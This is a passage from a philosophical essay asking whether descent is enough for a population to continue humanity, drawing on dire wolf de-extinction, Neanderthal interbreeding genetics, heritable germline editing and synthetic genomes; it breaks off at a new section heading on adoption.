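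The pups are therefore an imperfect test of descent against traits. They have no dire wolf ancestors, but they lack most of what made dire wolves different, so people who care only about traits can also deny that they are dire wolves. A better test would be an animal whose DNA a laboratory had synthesized from a computer file to match a dire wolf's exactly. Davinack and Daniels would still regard a population of such animals as newly assembled.

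Lynch, Davinack and Daniels are more open to animals grown from preserved cells. The last Pyrenean ibex, Celia, died in 2000, but researchers had kept some of her cells and later used them to produce a clone that lived for a few minutes. Lynch, though hostile to Colossal, counts this as the world's first de-extinction because the cells preserved hereditary continuity. Davinack and Daniels think that growing a frozen embryo resembles delayed reproduction.

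Suppose everyone died and a machine thawed some stored human embryos a thousand years later. The children would have a strong claim to belong to the human lineage. If the machine had instead synthesized the same DNA from a data file, their claim would be much weaker, although the two groups of children might be identical. A biologist who wants to get the history right has good reason to distinguish between them, but it's less obvious that someone who hopes humanity will continue should care which method the machine used.

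### The colony and the Earth

To see what the species concepts imply for humanity, suppose that ten thousand years from now a ship takes 20,000 people to a planet around another star, and nobody ever travels between that planet and Earth again. If populations keep mixing until then, everyone's family trees will have merged, so the colonists and the people who stay behind will descend from exactly the same people alive today.

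Half a million years later, the branches could no longer have fertile children together even if they met. The people on Earth have hardly changed, but the colonists have adapted to weak gravity and look very different. Judged by traits, only Earth's people are still *Homo sapiens*. Under Hennig's convention, neither branch is. If the colonists had kept our form and Earth's people had lost it, only the colonists would be *Homo sapiens* under the trait concept.

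Under the interbreeding concept, Earth's people and the colonists would be two species, but the concept doesn't determine which of them, if either, is the old one. Testing which branch could still have children with people like us might not settle it, because both might be able to, even if they couldn't have children with each other. This is possible because barriers to interbreeding can arise when a new gene variant in one population works badly with a new variant in the other, although each works well with the older genes.

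If descent is sufficient for continuing humanity, both branches continue it, whatever species they belong to. If descent is only necessary, both pass that test, but something else must determine whether they continue humanity. Two populations can both continue humanity even though one thing can't be identical to two different things, because continuing something doesn't require being identical to it. French and Italian both continue Latin, and nobody has to decide which of them really is Latin. Parfit argued for something similar about persons. If surgeons put each half of my brain into a different body, and two people woke up with my memories and character, I could not be identical to both of them. Parfit thought that I still shouldn't regard this as being as bad as death.

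Descent is less helpful when we have to choose between successors. Suppose we could leave behind a device that would one day save either Earth's people or the colonists from a disaster, but not both. Their ancestry gives us no reason to prefer either group. If the colonists still had language and Earth's people had lost their reason, as in the Stupid Virus, most of us would save the colonists. That preference fits the view that descent is one consideration among several, since descent counts equally for both groups and another consideration decides. But it is a problem for the view that descent is all we need to know about a successor.

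To separate the branches, Sauchelli suggests, on one version of his account, that a later species is properly related to ours only if it evolved from *Homo sapiens* and kept certain key features of the genus *Homo*. His examples include walking on two legs, using tools, living in complex societies and being able to use language. This would limit which descendants count, but each feature needs a defence. Colonists in weightless habitats who no longer walked would fail on the first feature, and it's hard to believe that walking matters as much as language.

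### Why the species boundary is a poor cut-off

Vagueness doesn't disqualify species boundaries. Old age has no first day, yet some people are old and others are not. A boundary that took fifty thousand years to cross could likewise separate the descendants who are part of humanity from those who are not.

A more serious difficulty is that a population's species can depend on events that make no difference to the population. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone on Earth a year after the ship leaves. Only one lineage is left, and if it never splits, under Hennig's convention the colonists remain *Homo sapiens* for as long as they last. If the asteroid misses, the same colonists, living the same lives, eventually become a new species. They may never find out whether the asteroid hit, and it would be very strange if that impact determined whether they continued humanity.

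Defining species by interbreeding or traits can avoid this result, but the boundary may then have little to do with what people hope will survive. A rearrangement of chromosomes can prevent two populations from having fertile children together without changing how their members think or live. The Stupid Virus, by contrast, leaves its victims in the same species. Taxonomists choose traits that help them tell populations apart, and jaw shape may work well for this.

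A defender of the descent test could instead base the cut-off on important traits, such as reason or the capacity for affection. That might give the test the cut-off it needs, but it would no longer be a species boundary, and the defender would have to explain why a being with all those traits also needs human ancestors to continue humanity.

Lineages also don't always stay apart after they split into separate species. In another article, National Geographic reports that Colossal's scientists think the dire wolf lineage began about 4.5 million years ago, when two kinds of early canid interbred. If a lineage can have two sources, a future population could continue both humanity and something else, much as people with Neanderthal ancestors already descend from more than one kind of human.

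## Do Neanderthals live on through us?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, but billions of people alive today have Neanderthal ancestors. If any amount of descent is enough for a population to continue, the Neanderthals never died out, though most people would say they did.

### How geneticists found the ancestors

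In 2010 Svante Pääbo's group in Leipzig published the first draft of a Neanderthal genome, with Richard Green as first author. According to *The Nobel prize in physiology and medicine*, the draft contained more than four billion DNA letters from three Neanderthals, and the group compared it with the genomes of five living people.

*Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* describes the test that Green and his colleagues devised to look for interbreeding. Line up the DNA of an African, a European, a Neanderthal and a chimpanzee, in that order. Write A for the older variant at each place, which the chimpanzee has, and B for a newer one. Then count only the places where the Neanderthal has B and exactly one of the two living people shares it. The pattern is ABBA if that person is the European and BABA if it is the African. Without interbreeding, chance should produce both patterns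 equally often, so the statistic

D = (ABBA − BABA) / (ABBA + BABA)

should be close to zero. The group found that Neanderthals matched Europeans and Asians more often than Africans, and estimated that some living populations owe 1 to 4 per cent of their DNA to Neanderthals.

The excess of shared DNA could have arisen without interbreeding if early humans in Africa lived in separate groups, one of which gave rise both to the Neanderthals and, much later, to the people who left Africa. Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012) distinguished between the two explanations in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans* by estimating when the DNA had entered the population. Crossovers shorten inherited blocks of DNA over the generations, so long blocks must have arrived recently. The pattern in Europeans pointed to mixing 47,000 to 65,000 years ago, long after the lineages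 had separated.

### How much is left

Chen, Velazquez-Arcelay and Capra (2025) estimate in *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* that 1 to 2 per cent of the genome of each person outside sub-Saharan Africa is Neanderthal. *An Archaic Reference-Free Method to Jointly Infer Neanderthal and Denisovan Introgressed Segments* gives 2 to 3 per cent.

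Early methods could detect little Neanderthal DNA in Africans, because many of them used African genomes as a baseline assumed to contain none. In 2020 Joshua Akey's laboratory at Princeton dropped that assumption, and Princeton University (2020) reported that every modern population studied so far carried some Neanderthal DNA. National Geographic gave the amount in African populations as about a third of that in Europeans and Asians, but later work by Akey's laboratory showed that part of the resemblance between African and Neanderthal genomes came from human DNA in Neanderthals. Other estimates for African populations are around 0.2 per cent, most of which probably arrived with people moving back from Eurasia.

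Other extinct relatives besides the Neanderthals also left descendants. Geneticists discovered the Denisovans by sequencing DNA from a small finger bone, and Papuans get 3 to 4 per cent of their ancestry from them. *Accounting for gene flow from unsampled ghost populations while estimating evolutionary history* reports signs of a still older mixture in African hunter-gatherers, with an unsampled population whose line may have separated from ours as much as 1.7 million years ago.

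Different people carry different fragments, so a population preserves far more of the Neanderthal genome than any one member does. Skov, Coll Macià and colleagues (2020), in *The nature of Neanderthal introgression revealed by 27,566 Icelandic genomes*, pooled the fragments from all those Icelanders and found that the fragments covered 38 to 48 per cent of the genome the researchers could examine. About 85 per cent of the fragments looked Neanderthal, and most of the others were of unknown origin. *Decoding triancestral origins, archaic introgression, and natural selection in the Japanese population* found about 49 million letters of Neanderthal DNA per person but 772 million across the whole sample.

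How much Neanderthal DNA survives worldwide is less certain. Chen and colleagues compared twelve published maps of it and found that about 77 per cent of the human genome was marked as Neanderthal in somebody on at least one map, but only about 4 per cent was on all the maps they compared. One unusual method causes much of the disagreement, and leaving it out raises the share on which the maps agree to about 11 per cent. The fragments also come from several Neanderthals, so joining them would not recreate the genome of anyone who ever lived.

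### When they met

Two papers published in December 2024 narrowed the date of the main interbreeding. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, traced segments of Neanderthal DNA in the genomes of 59 ancient and 275 living people. They attributed the vast majority of this DNA to one extended period between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, dated the mixing using genomes from people who lived soon after it. They sequenced bones from a cave at Ranis in Germany and a skull from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, and found that they came from a single population of a few hundred people. On the simplest model, blocks of Neanderthal DNA average about 100/t centimorgans after t generations, where a centimorgan is a stretch with a 1 per cent chance of a crossover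 in each generation. The blocks in these genomes were long enough to put the mixing only 56 to 98 generations earlier, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years a generation. Radiocarbon dating puts the death of one of the Ranis men between 43,400 and 46,580 years ago, which places the mixing 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. All non-Africans sequenced so far carry blocks from the same episode, so their ancestors must still have formed a common population at that time.

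DNA had been moving from modern humans into Neanderthals for much longer. Li, Comi and colleagues looked for it in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, a 2024 paper from Akey's laboratory. Because Neanderthals were few, the two copies of each of their chromosomes were usually very similar. Stretches where the copies differ a lot may have come from the more varied modern human population. The group estimated that modern humans contributed 2.5 per cent of one Neanderthal genome, from Vindija in Croatia, and 3.7 per cent of another, from the Altai mountains in Siberia. Fuller-Wright, in *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*, reports contacts about 200,000 to 250,000 years ago and 100,000 to 120,000 years ago, before the largest wave. The children of those earlier unions stayed with the Neanderthals, so they left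 no record in people living today.

### What selection removed

In a small population, chance can spread mildly harmful variants that natural selection would remove from a large one. Neanderthals probably had many of these, and some of their other variants may have worked poorly with modern human genes. The first mixed children inherited them in very long blocks. When selection removed a harmful variant, it also removed the harmless DNA around it. Later crossovers separated harmless pieces from harmful ones, giving the harmless pieces a better chance of lasting. Skov and colleagues found that regions with more crossovers contain more archaic DNA.

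Most of this happened within about 100 generations, according to Iasi and colleagues. It left "deserts", long regions where living people have almost no Neanderthal DNA. One includes *FOXP2*, a gene that some researchers have linked to language. But Chen and colleagues found no significant common function among the genes in the group of deserts that includes this one, so the desert doesn't by itself show that selection favored our speech over that of Neanderthals.

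The surviving Neanderthal DNA seems to have modest effects. Skov and colleagues examined 271 traits in Icelanders and found five associations driven by archaic variants. Nearby ordinary human variants better explained most of the associations that earlier studies had credited to Neanderthal DNA.

### Absorbed or replaced?

Akey avoids the word "extinction" because he thinks Neanderthals "were largely absorbed". His group lowered the estimate of the Neanderthal breeding population by about 20 per cent, and he thinks the population dwindled until its last members joined the far more numerous modern humans. The anthropologist Fred Smith proposed this assimilation model in 1989.

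In *Tracing the wave of Neanderthal-modern interactions*, Hawks describes how modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals. A modern population growing by 2 to 4 per cent a generation would have advanced about 20 kilometres each generation, mixing with local Neanderthals as it went. After 7,000 years it would have covered 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres, and nearly all the Neanderthals' remaining descendants would have been modern people with a few per cent of Neanderthal ancestry. A 2026 preprint that Hawks discusses supports this account, since Neanderthal ancestry in ancient genomes rises slightly along the route and stops rising in France.

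But a little interbreeding can leave 2 per cent of a genome behind even if most Neanderthals had no modern descendants. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, simulated the expansion and found that the gradient could arise with strong reproductive isolation between the two groups. This fits what Pääbo earlier called "leaky replacement" at least as well as it fits absorption. Some late Neanderthals also showed no visible signs of failing. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, reports that geneticists found almost no mating between close relatives among 27 individuals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The last few bands may have been largely absorbed, but the DNA doesn't show that Neanderthals in general were.

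Absorption may also appeal partly because it sounds gentler than extinction. If the last Neanderthals married into neighbouring bands and grew old among their grandchildren, that was a better end than starvation or massacre, but it was better for them because of how they lived and died. We can't tell from their genomes how willing any of the unions were.

### If any descent is enough

Under the most generous version of the descent criterion, these details don't matter, and Neanderthals continue because they have descendants. The people of Ranis make this hard to accept. They were *Homo sapiens*, yet Sümer and colleagues found no sign that they left descendants among people alive today, though someone living could still descend from them without carrying any of their DNA. The people of Ranis could truthfully have been told that their kind would still be around in 45,000 years, because *Homo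 sapiens* still exists. Telling Neanderthals the same would have been misleading at best, despite their billions of living descendants.

A defender of the descent test can answer that it applies to populations, and that the Ranis people belonged to a wider population that has descendants. That is fair, but the Neanderthals did too, since all these groups were, as Fuller-Wright notes, humans in the broad sense. If that broad group is the population that matters, only one variety of human ended 40,000 years ago. If a narrower group matters, we need more than descent to decide who belongs to it.

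### Choosing a threshold

The obvious repair is to require a minimum share of ancestry, but there are several ways to measure how much ancestry survives. Neanderthal DNA makes up about 2 per cent of the genome of a typical European or Asian. Pooled across a population, the surviving fragments may cover about half of the Neanderthal genome. The total amount of DNA gives a third measure. About seven billion people live outside sub-Saharan Africa, and if 1.5 per cent of each genome is Neanderthal, together they carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 100 million Neanderthals would. The revised estimate of the Neanderthal breeding population is about 2,400. The number alive at any time was larger but nowhere near 100 million, so there is more Neanderthal DNA in living people today than there ever was in living Neanderthals.

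The share of Neanderthal ancestry in an average descendant is the most natural measure, and it gives the answer most people expect. It still needs a minimum, and small changes in the share can then have strange effects. Hawks reports that when farmers from southwest Asia spread through Europe, they lowered Neanderthal ancestry there by about half a percentage point, because they had less of it themselves. If the minimum fell within that gap, the Neanderthals would have survived the Ice Age in Europe and then ended, without anyone noticing, when the farmers arrived.

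Requiring more than half is less arbitrary, since it picks out whichever population contributed most, but it makes survival depend on the size of the neighbouring population. Suppose a thousand islanders intermarry freely with another people and have as many children each as anyone else. The islanders continue if there are five hundred of the others but come to an end if there are five thousand, though each islander may have lived the same life and left the same number of grandchildren in either case. A defender could avoid an arbitrary cut-off by saying that Neanderthals continue to a small degree. But this implies that they continue slightly more in Japan than in France, because East Asians have a little more Neanderthal DNA than Europeans, and it is hard to see why anyone who cared about the Neanderthals would be glad of that difference.

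Perhaps Neanderthals ended because their way of life did. They hunted, made tools and treated one another's injuries, but no community today thinks of itself as carrying on what they did, and nobody knew they had existed until people dug up their bones and recognised them. This seems a better explanation of why we call them extinct. If so, descent is not a sufficient test, and may not be the test at all. Loss of a way of life can't be the whole test either. Nobody now lives as the people of Ranis did, yet we don't say that humanity has ended since, and customs that change a little in each generation do seem different from customs that stop.

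### Two per cent human

If present humans were in the Neanderthals' place, the world fifty thousand years from now would belong to a people who came from somewhere else. A few of us would have had children with them, and 2 per cent of their ancestry would be human. They would know about us from our bones and from concrete ruins they only partly understood, and occasionally one of them would learn of this ancestry from a genetic test. Would humanity have continued through them?

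Most of us would say that Neanderthals do not live on through us. But if inheriting 2 per cent of our DNA from Neanderthals is enough for them to live on in us, humanity should also live on in successors who inherit 2 per cent of their DNA from us.

Someone might object that the cases aren't alike, because Neanderthals and modern humans were so similar. Much of the other 98 per cent of a European's DNA also matches a Neanderthal's, because the two had common ancestors. If the newcomers were just as similar to us, with language, jokes and grief for their dead, the idea that something of humanity survives would be more attractive. But it would be nearly as attractive if they had inherited none of our DNA, and inheriting 2 per cent would be no comfort if they were mindless.

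Some modern humans met Neanderthals 200,000 years ago and may have had children who stayed with the Neanderthals. Suppose everyone in Africa had died soon afterwards. Humanity's only descendants would then have been Neanderthals, with perhaps 3 or 4 per cent of their DNA from modern humans. I doubt many people would say *Homo sapiens* had survived. Some might say the loss would have been smaller than it looks, because Neanderthals were capable of much that we value in ourselves, but they would have been capable of it without our DNA.

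### The tributary and the main stem

A defender of descent can reply that Neanderthals are an unfair test because they contributed only a small share of our ancestry. On this view, a population continues only in descendants who get most of their ancestry from it. Neanderthals therefore don't continue in us, and present humans wouldn't continue in the 2 per cent people, as most of us expect. Present humans would continue in descendants who evolved in the usual way, because no other living species can have children with us, so all of those descendants' ancestry would come from people like us.

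This is a good reply to the Neanderthal case, although it means accepting the majority threshold along with the case of the islanders. It also assumes that there is a main line of descent. If three populations merge in equal parts, none of them contributes most of the ancestry, and it would be odd to conclude that all three had ended when their families had only grown larger.

Which population counts as the main stem may also depend on what one traces. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, argues that the Neanderthals could have formed by mixture. On his proposal, a population from the modern human lineage spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago, bringing a new way of making stone tools called Levallois. It interbred so much with the people already there that its descendants ended up with about 95 per cent local ancestry. But they kept the newcomers' toolmaking, along with their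 Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, or their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. Reich shows only that this is feasible. If it happened, the main stem by ancestry was the local population, while the toolmaking tradition came from the newcomers.

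## Would editing the human germline break the line?

Biologists can now change single letters of an embryo's DNA, so people are beginning to have some say in which of their genes survive. Critics of heritable germline editing, which changes the DNA that later generations inherit, have warned for decades that it could end the human species. The descent criterion seems to imply that it could not, since an edited child still has human parents.

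### How to edit an embryo

Heritable editing requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), because nobody can safely reach an embryo conceived in the ordinary way. A doctor collects eggs. An embryologist fertilises them in a dish and adds an editing tool, ideally before the first cell divides, so that every later cell inherits the change. After several days, the embryologist removes a few cells to check the result, then transfers a promising embryo to the womb.

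CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, uses a short guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut both strands there. The cell then repairs the cut, which embryos do poorly. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a gene variant that causes blindness. Zimmer (2026) reports that the repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome.

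Base editors are gentler, because they nick one strand and convert a single letter into another. Egli's group tried them on human embryos and published the results in September 2026. In some experiments the edit reached every cell, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). But large deletions still happened occasionally, and some embryos became mosaics, with different DNA in different cells. Egli thinks the method is currently too dangerous for the clinic. Even a good edit would be hard to confirm, because testing a sample of cells can't show that the others are right, and testing them all would destroy the embryo, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

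Gene therapy for a patient changes cells such as blood stem cells, but not eggs or sperm. In 2025 doctors used a custom-made base editor to treat a baby with a potentially lethal disorder. Patients who receive such treatments can still pass the mutation on to their children, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

### The children already born

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, and a third child followed. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. His data showed that instead of the natural 32-letter deletion that makes some people resistant to HIV, the twins had new changes nearby, whose effects nobody had tested. Chinese authorities imprisoned him for three years. He said in January 2026 that all three children were healthy,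 but Zimmer notes that no independent scientist has evaluated them.

He Jiankui's experiment was reckless, but it raises no puzzle about descent, because the children plainly descend from the couples whose eggs and sperm he used. Mitochondrial donation is more puzzling. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which normally comes only from the mother. Some women carry harmful variants in this DNA. To help them, embryologists in Newcastle fertilise one of the mother's eggs and one of a donor's with the father's sperm. They then remove the nuclear DNA, which makes up the 23 pairs of chromosomes, from the donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the mother's.

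A New York team working in Mexico reported the first birth after a similar procedure in 2016, and the Newcastle team reported eight births in 2025. These children carry DNA from three people. The donor supplies about 16,600 letters of DNA, compared with some three billion in a single set of chromosomes, and daughters can pass the donor's DNA to their own children. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015 without classing it as genetic modification, and British law doesn't treat the donor as a parent.

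People seem to trace descent through the nuclear DNA rather than the rest of the cell. The donor supplies nearly all of the cell that grows into the child, yet hardly anyone considers her the main biological mother and the woman who provided the nuclear DNA a minor contributor.

### The species-altering objection

In 2002, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes. They called these interventions species-altering and argued that no scientist, company or country may make them on everyone's behalf. Above all, they feared that posthumans might consider ordinary people fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary people might attack first.

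The risk that humans and posthumans would kill one another could be a good reason for a treaty, but it has little to do with descent. Posthumans would still descend from humans, and people with common ancestors have often killed one another. Annas and his co-authors worried about what a change of species would do to people, and they could be right even if both groups continued humanity.

UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome is often quoted on the same side. It states that the genome underlies the "fundamental unity" of the human family and is, in a symbolic sense, the heritage of humanity. But it also states that the genome by its nature evolves, so it can hardly require the genome to stay the same. It suggests only that germline interventions could be contrary to human dignity.

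The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from the same year, is stricter and binds the countries that have ratified it. Article 13 permits changes to a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Because of the word "aim", doctors may still use a cancer treatment that happens to damage sperm.

Article 13 is hard to justify as a way of preserving the species. Sickle cell disease usually results from a change in one letter of DNA. Restoring the letter that most people have would make an embryo's genome more typical of humans, but Article 13 forbids that edit as well as adding a jellyfish gene. Safety and descendants' inability to consent explain the rule better.

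Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, put the objection in terms of human nature, which he described as lying "on the operating table". Michael Sandel's *The Case against Perfection* (2007) is often discussed alongside Kass, and *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (Kornienko 2025) answers the two together. But Sandel is mostly worried that parents who design their children lose the ability to accept them as gifts. A designed child with an ordinary genome would still trouble him, so his argument doesn't depend on whether our descendants remain human.

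### Six million letters

Kornienko, who works in both philosophy and genetics, doubts that permitting heritable editing could produce a new species. Two people differ at about 3 million base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, or roughly one in every thousand. A person and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many. Kornienko supposes that a smaller difference from us, two base pairs in every thousand or about 6 million, would make enhanced people a new species, but she argues that enhancement is likely to change far fewer.

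Egli's experience supports her. He told Zimmer that editors could perhaps change three to five genes in one embryo before the risk of failure became too great. At five letters per generation, 6 million changes would take 1.2 million generations, or about 30 million years. If a child has about 150 new mutations, as Lynch said in the argument over dire wolves, random mutation changes the genome thirty times as fast as the editors would. Better tools would shorten the time, but they would have to be many thousands of times better.

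Counting differences in DNA letters is a poor way to tell species apart. Any two strangers already have half as many differences as Kornienko's threshold requires, yet nobody thinks they are halfway to being separate species, because most of the differences do nothing. A few well-chosen changes could matter more. Kornienko accepts this and puts more weight on reproductive isolation, which keeps two groups from having children together. Isolation can arise quickly, as it did when an immigrant finch bred with local birds on one of the Galápagos islands. The hybrids had unusually large beaks and failed to attract local mates, so they bred among themselves and became a separate population within two generations.

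Enhanced people might also prefer one another as partners, but Kornienko doubts they would do so without exception unless a state forced them to. They would also be too varied to form a single group, since some parents would want musical children and others sprinters. She concludes that a new human species would require totalitarian control of reproduction, and adds that a government capable of that would ignore a ban on editing.

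Genetic engineers could also block interbreeding directly, by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other or by rearranging the chromosomes so much that an embryo with one edited and one unedited parent would die. Kornienko replies that parents would have no reason to want this, because it would not benefit the child and would prevent the child from later having children with most people.

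Added chromosomes are a harder case for her. In *Redesigning Humans* (2002), Gregory Stock suggested that enhancements could be placed on an extra pair of artificial chromosomes, leaving the other 46 unchanged. Parents might choose this because it seemed safer than rewriting existing genes, and lower fertility with everyone else would be a side effect. One extra pair probably wouldn't stop the groups from interbreeding. Przewalski's horses have 66 chromosomes and domestic horses have 64, yet their hybrid foals are fertile. Several incompatible additions over many generations might stop it, even if nobody planned a new species.

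Kornienko borrows a test from the philosopher Norman Daniels for whether a change alters human nature. The change must be large and widespread, and it must affect traits that matter to us. Daniels says that pigs that make human proteins still have pig nature, but talking pigs would not. Kornienko thinks widespread change is especially unlikely, since most parents would have to choose IVF and then choose the same edit.

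Inheritance alone would probably not spread an edit either. In a population of constant size N, a single new copy of a variant that neither helps nor harms has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually reaching everyone. For eight billion people, that is one in 16 billion. If carriers had 1 per cent more children than others, the variant would have about a 2 per cent chance of lasting, according to an approximation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. So an edited child could well become an ancestor of everyone alive while the edit died out.

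### Posthumans as descendants

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) thinks that a posthuman species is biologically possible in the very long run, and asks whether we should want one. He starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that people who are going to have children should have those with the best prospects of a good life. Applied to humanity as a whole, this seems to imply that if posthuman lives would be the best ones, we should aim for posthuman descendants. Human extinction might then be in posthumanity's interests. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, but argues that a full programme to carry it out would be "ethically flawed".

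The posthumans would descend from us, so anyone who thinks descent is sufficient needs another reason to oppose the programme. There are plenty, including what might happen to people who refused to take part. Savulescu writes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", but if the new beings were our descendants, the line would still continue genealogically.

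### What is happening in 2026

Companies that want to edit embryos have so far been short-lived. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for a company called Manhattan Project. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, has since closed, as has its Californian rival Bootstrap Bio. According to a WIRED report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the causes were money problems and internal conflict. In March 2026 Tie started Origin Genomics, which promises to correct genes for severe inherited diseases under independent ethical oversight. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company is testing its technology on cells.

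Another start-up, Preventive, has told journalists that it is interested only in hereditary disease. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it will not bring a baby to term until laboratory research has shown that the method is safe, according to KQED. Undark (2026) quotes a grander prediction, that historians will remember a conference at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, as the moment when humans "seized control of their own evolution". Editing is limited to about five genes per embryo, so that degree of control is still some way off.

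The medical need for germline editing is small, because couples at risk can usually have their IVF embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. When both parents carry a cystic fibrosis variant, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of not having the disease. Editing would help only in the rare cases where every embryo would inherit the disorder. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov therefore suspects that demand will come mainly from people who want to improve their babies, and he told Zimmer that the Columbia work amounts to a manual for them.

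Editing for improvement would mean changing many genes at once. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Peter Visscher, Savulescu and two colleagues estimated that editing about ten well-chosen variants could cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from about 5 per cent to under 1 per cent, and greatly reduce the risk of several other common diseases. Their model assumes that the edits are safe, that researchers know which variants cause disease, and that the effects add up. In a commentary in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called such editing unsafe and unproven. For most common diseases, geneticists know which stretches of DNA go with higher risk but often not which letter is responsible, and a variant that protects against one illness can make another more likely. The critics are right about the present, but if the model is even roughly correct, changing ten letters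 of DNA could affect someone's life more than the 3 million letters by which they differ from a neighbour.

A survey that Françoise Baylis and colleagues published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions. Others have no clear rule, so Kornienko slightly overstates the case in describing it as banned worldwide, though Wits University reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting it. In the United States, a clause that Congress has attached to spending laws since 2015 prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines and withdrew the section a year later after protests. A national meeting on the subject in October 2026 reached no decision.

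Leading scientists called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing in 2019, and organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium in 2025. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson urged enforceable international rules. Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan think the case for prohibition is weakening. They argue that new molecular methods could make heritable edits reversible, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). That would help with mistakes noticed in time, though a descendant would still live with the edit until it was reversed.

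### From one letter to a whole genome

Suppose a couple's embryo receives a single edit. The University of Cambridge describes base editing as changing one base pair among about three billion, and nobody would think that this cut the child off from its parents. A thousand edits wouldn't cut the child off either. That is only about seven times the number of new mutations in every child, although the edits could have far greater effects.

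Suppose editors change 3 million letters in the genome of a couple's embryo to make it match a stranger's. A DNA test would show the child to be the stranger's identical twin. In the genealogical sense, the child still descends from the couple, because the embryo began as their egg and sperm. The genetic sense gives no clear answer, because the couple supplied the 99.9 per cent of the letters that the editors left alone, but the stranger has those same letters.

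With about 9 million edits, the couple could have a child with a Neanderthal genome, copied from a file that geneticists made from old bones. This child would belong to our lineage by the reasoning that Davinack and Daniels applied to the edited grey wolves. If everyone had children this way, the next generation would have Neanderthal genomes, although all its ancestors would be *Homo sapiens*.

Editors with enough skill could give an embryo any genome that a human womb could carry, including one that would leave people with it unable to ever learn to speak. An edited embryo still has parents, so no number of edits ends genealogical descent. But editing makes descent a much worse guide to what our successors would be like. In ordinary reproduction, children resemble their parents because they inherit their parents' DNA, so a test of descent is also a rough test of resemblance. That may be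 why descent seems like such a natural test.

A defender of the test could say that descent depends on how much of a population's DNA is copied from ours. The Neanderthal children would then continue humanity less fully than children with a few edits, because the DNA that makes them Neanderthals wasn't copied from ours. But if descent is a matter of copying, the copying may not have to happen inside a body.

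In 2010 Craig Venter's institute synthesised a bacterial genome of about 1.08 million letters from a computer file and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell grew and divided, and its offspring had the traits of the species in the file. Venter called the result the first self-replicating species whose parent was a computer, although this description leaves out the cell that received the DNA. A human genome is nearly 3,000 times as long, and nobody has built one. The Synthetic Human Genome Project, which began in Britain in 2025, aims to make a single human chromosome first.

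Suppose chemists eventually learn to build every human chromosome. A laboratory could then read a couple's DNA into a file, shuffle it as their bodies would have done, build the chromosomes and put them into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed. The egg comes from a human being, so the chain of living cells is unbroken. But if we judge this case as most people judge mitochondrial donation, the child is the couple's and not the donor's, even though only copied information connects the child to the couple.

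The philosopher James Griesemer holds that reproduction requires material overlap, meaning that a physical part of the parent becomes part of the offspring. Ordinary children meet this condition because they begin as their parents' cells, but the child from the file has no such link to the couple. Over several generations, however, hardly any of the original material has to last. A dividing cell separates the two strands of each DNA molecule and builds a new partner for each, so a great-grandchild inherits mostly the sequence, in DNA built from atoms in food that later generations ate. Retroviruses don't meet the condition even for one generation, because they copy their genes from RNA into DNA and then back into new RNA, yet biologists still trace their lineages. If a line of descent can pass through a different molecule, I can't see why a computer file must end it.

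The file does have to come from somebody. If a program produced the same sequence by chance, the child would have no more claim to human ancestors than the woman on the distant planet. In an intermediate case, a laboratory could assemble a genome from short pieces of ten thousand people's DNA. A population of children made this way would have inherited all its DNA from humanity, but the children would have no mother or father and therefore no family tree.

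If the human line can run through a digital copy of a genome, it is harder to use descent to exclude other successors. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason why the line can't also run through a digital copy of a brain. They might answer that human reproduction has always copied DNA, which is true but doesn't explain why we should care more about that copy. Requiring an unbroken line of bodies and cells would exclude machines. But if laboratories ever learn to build the egg as well as the genome, that requirement would also exclude children who have their parents' eyes and perhaps their temperaments.

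## What does adoption show about whose children are ours?

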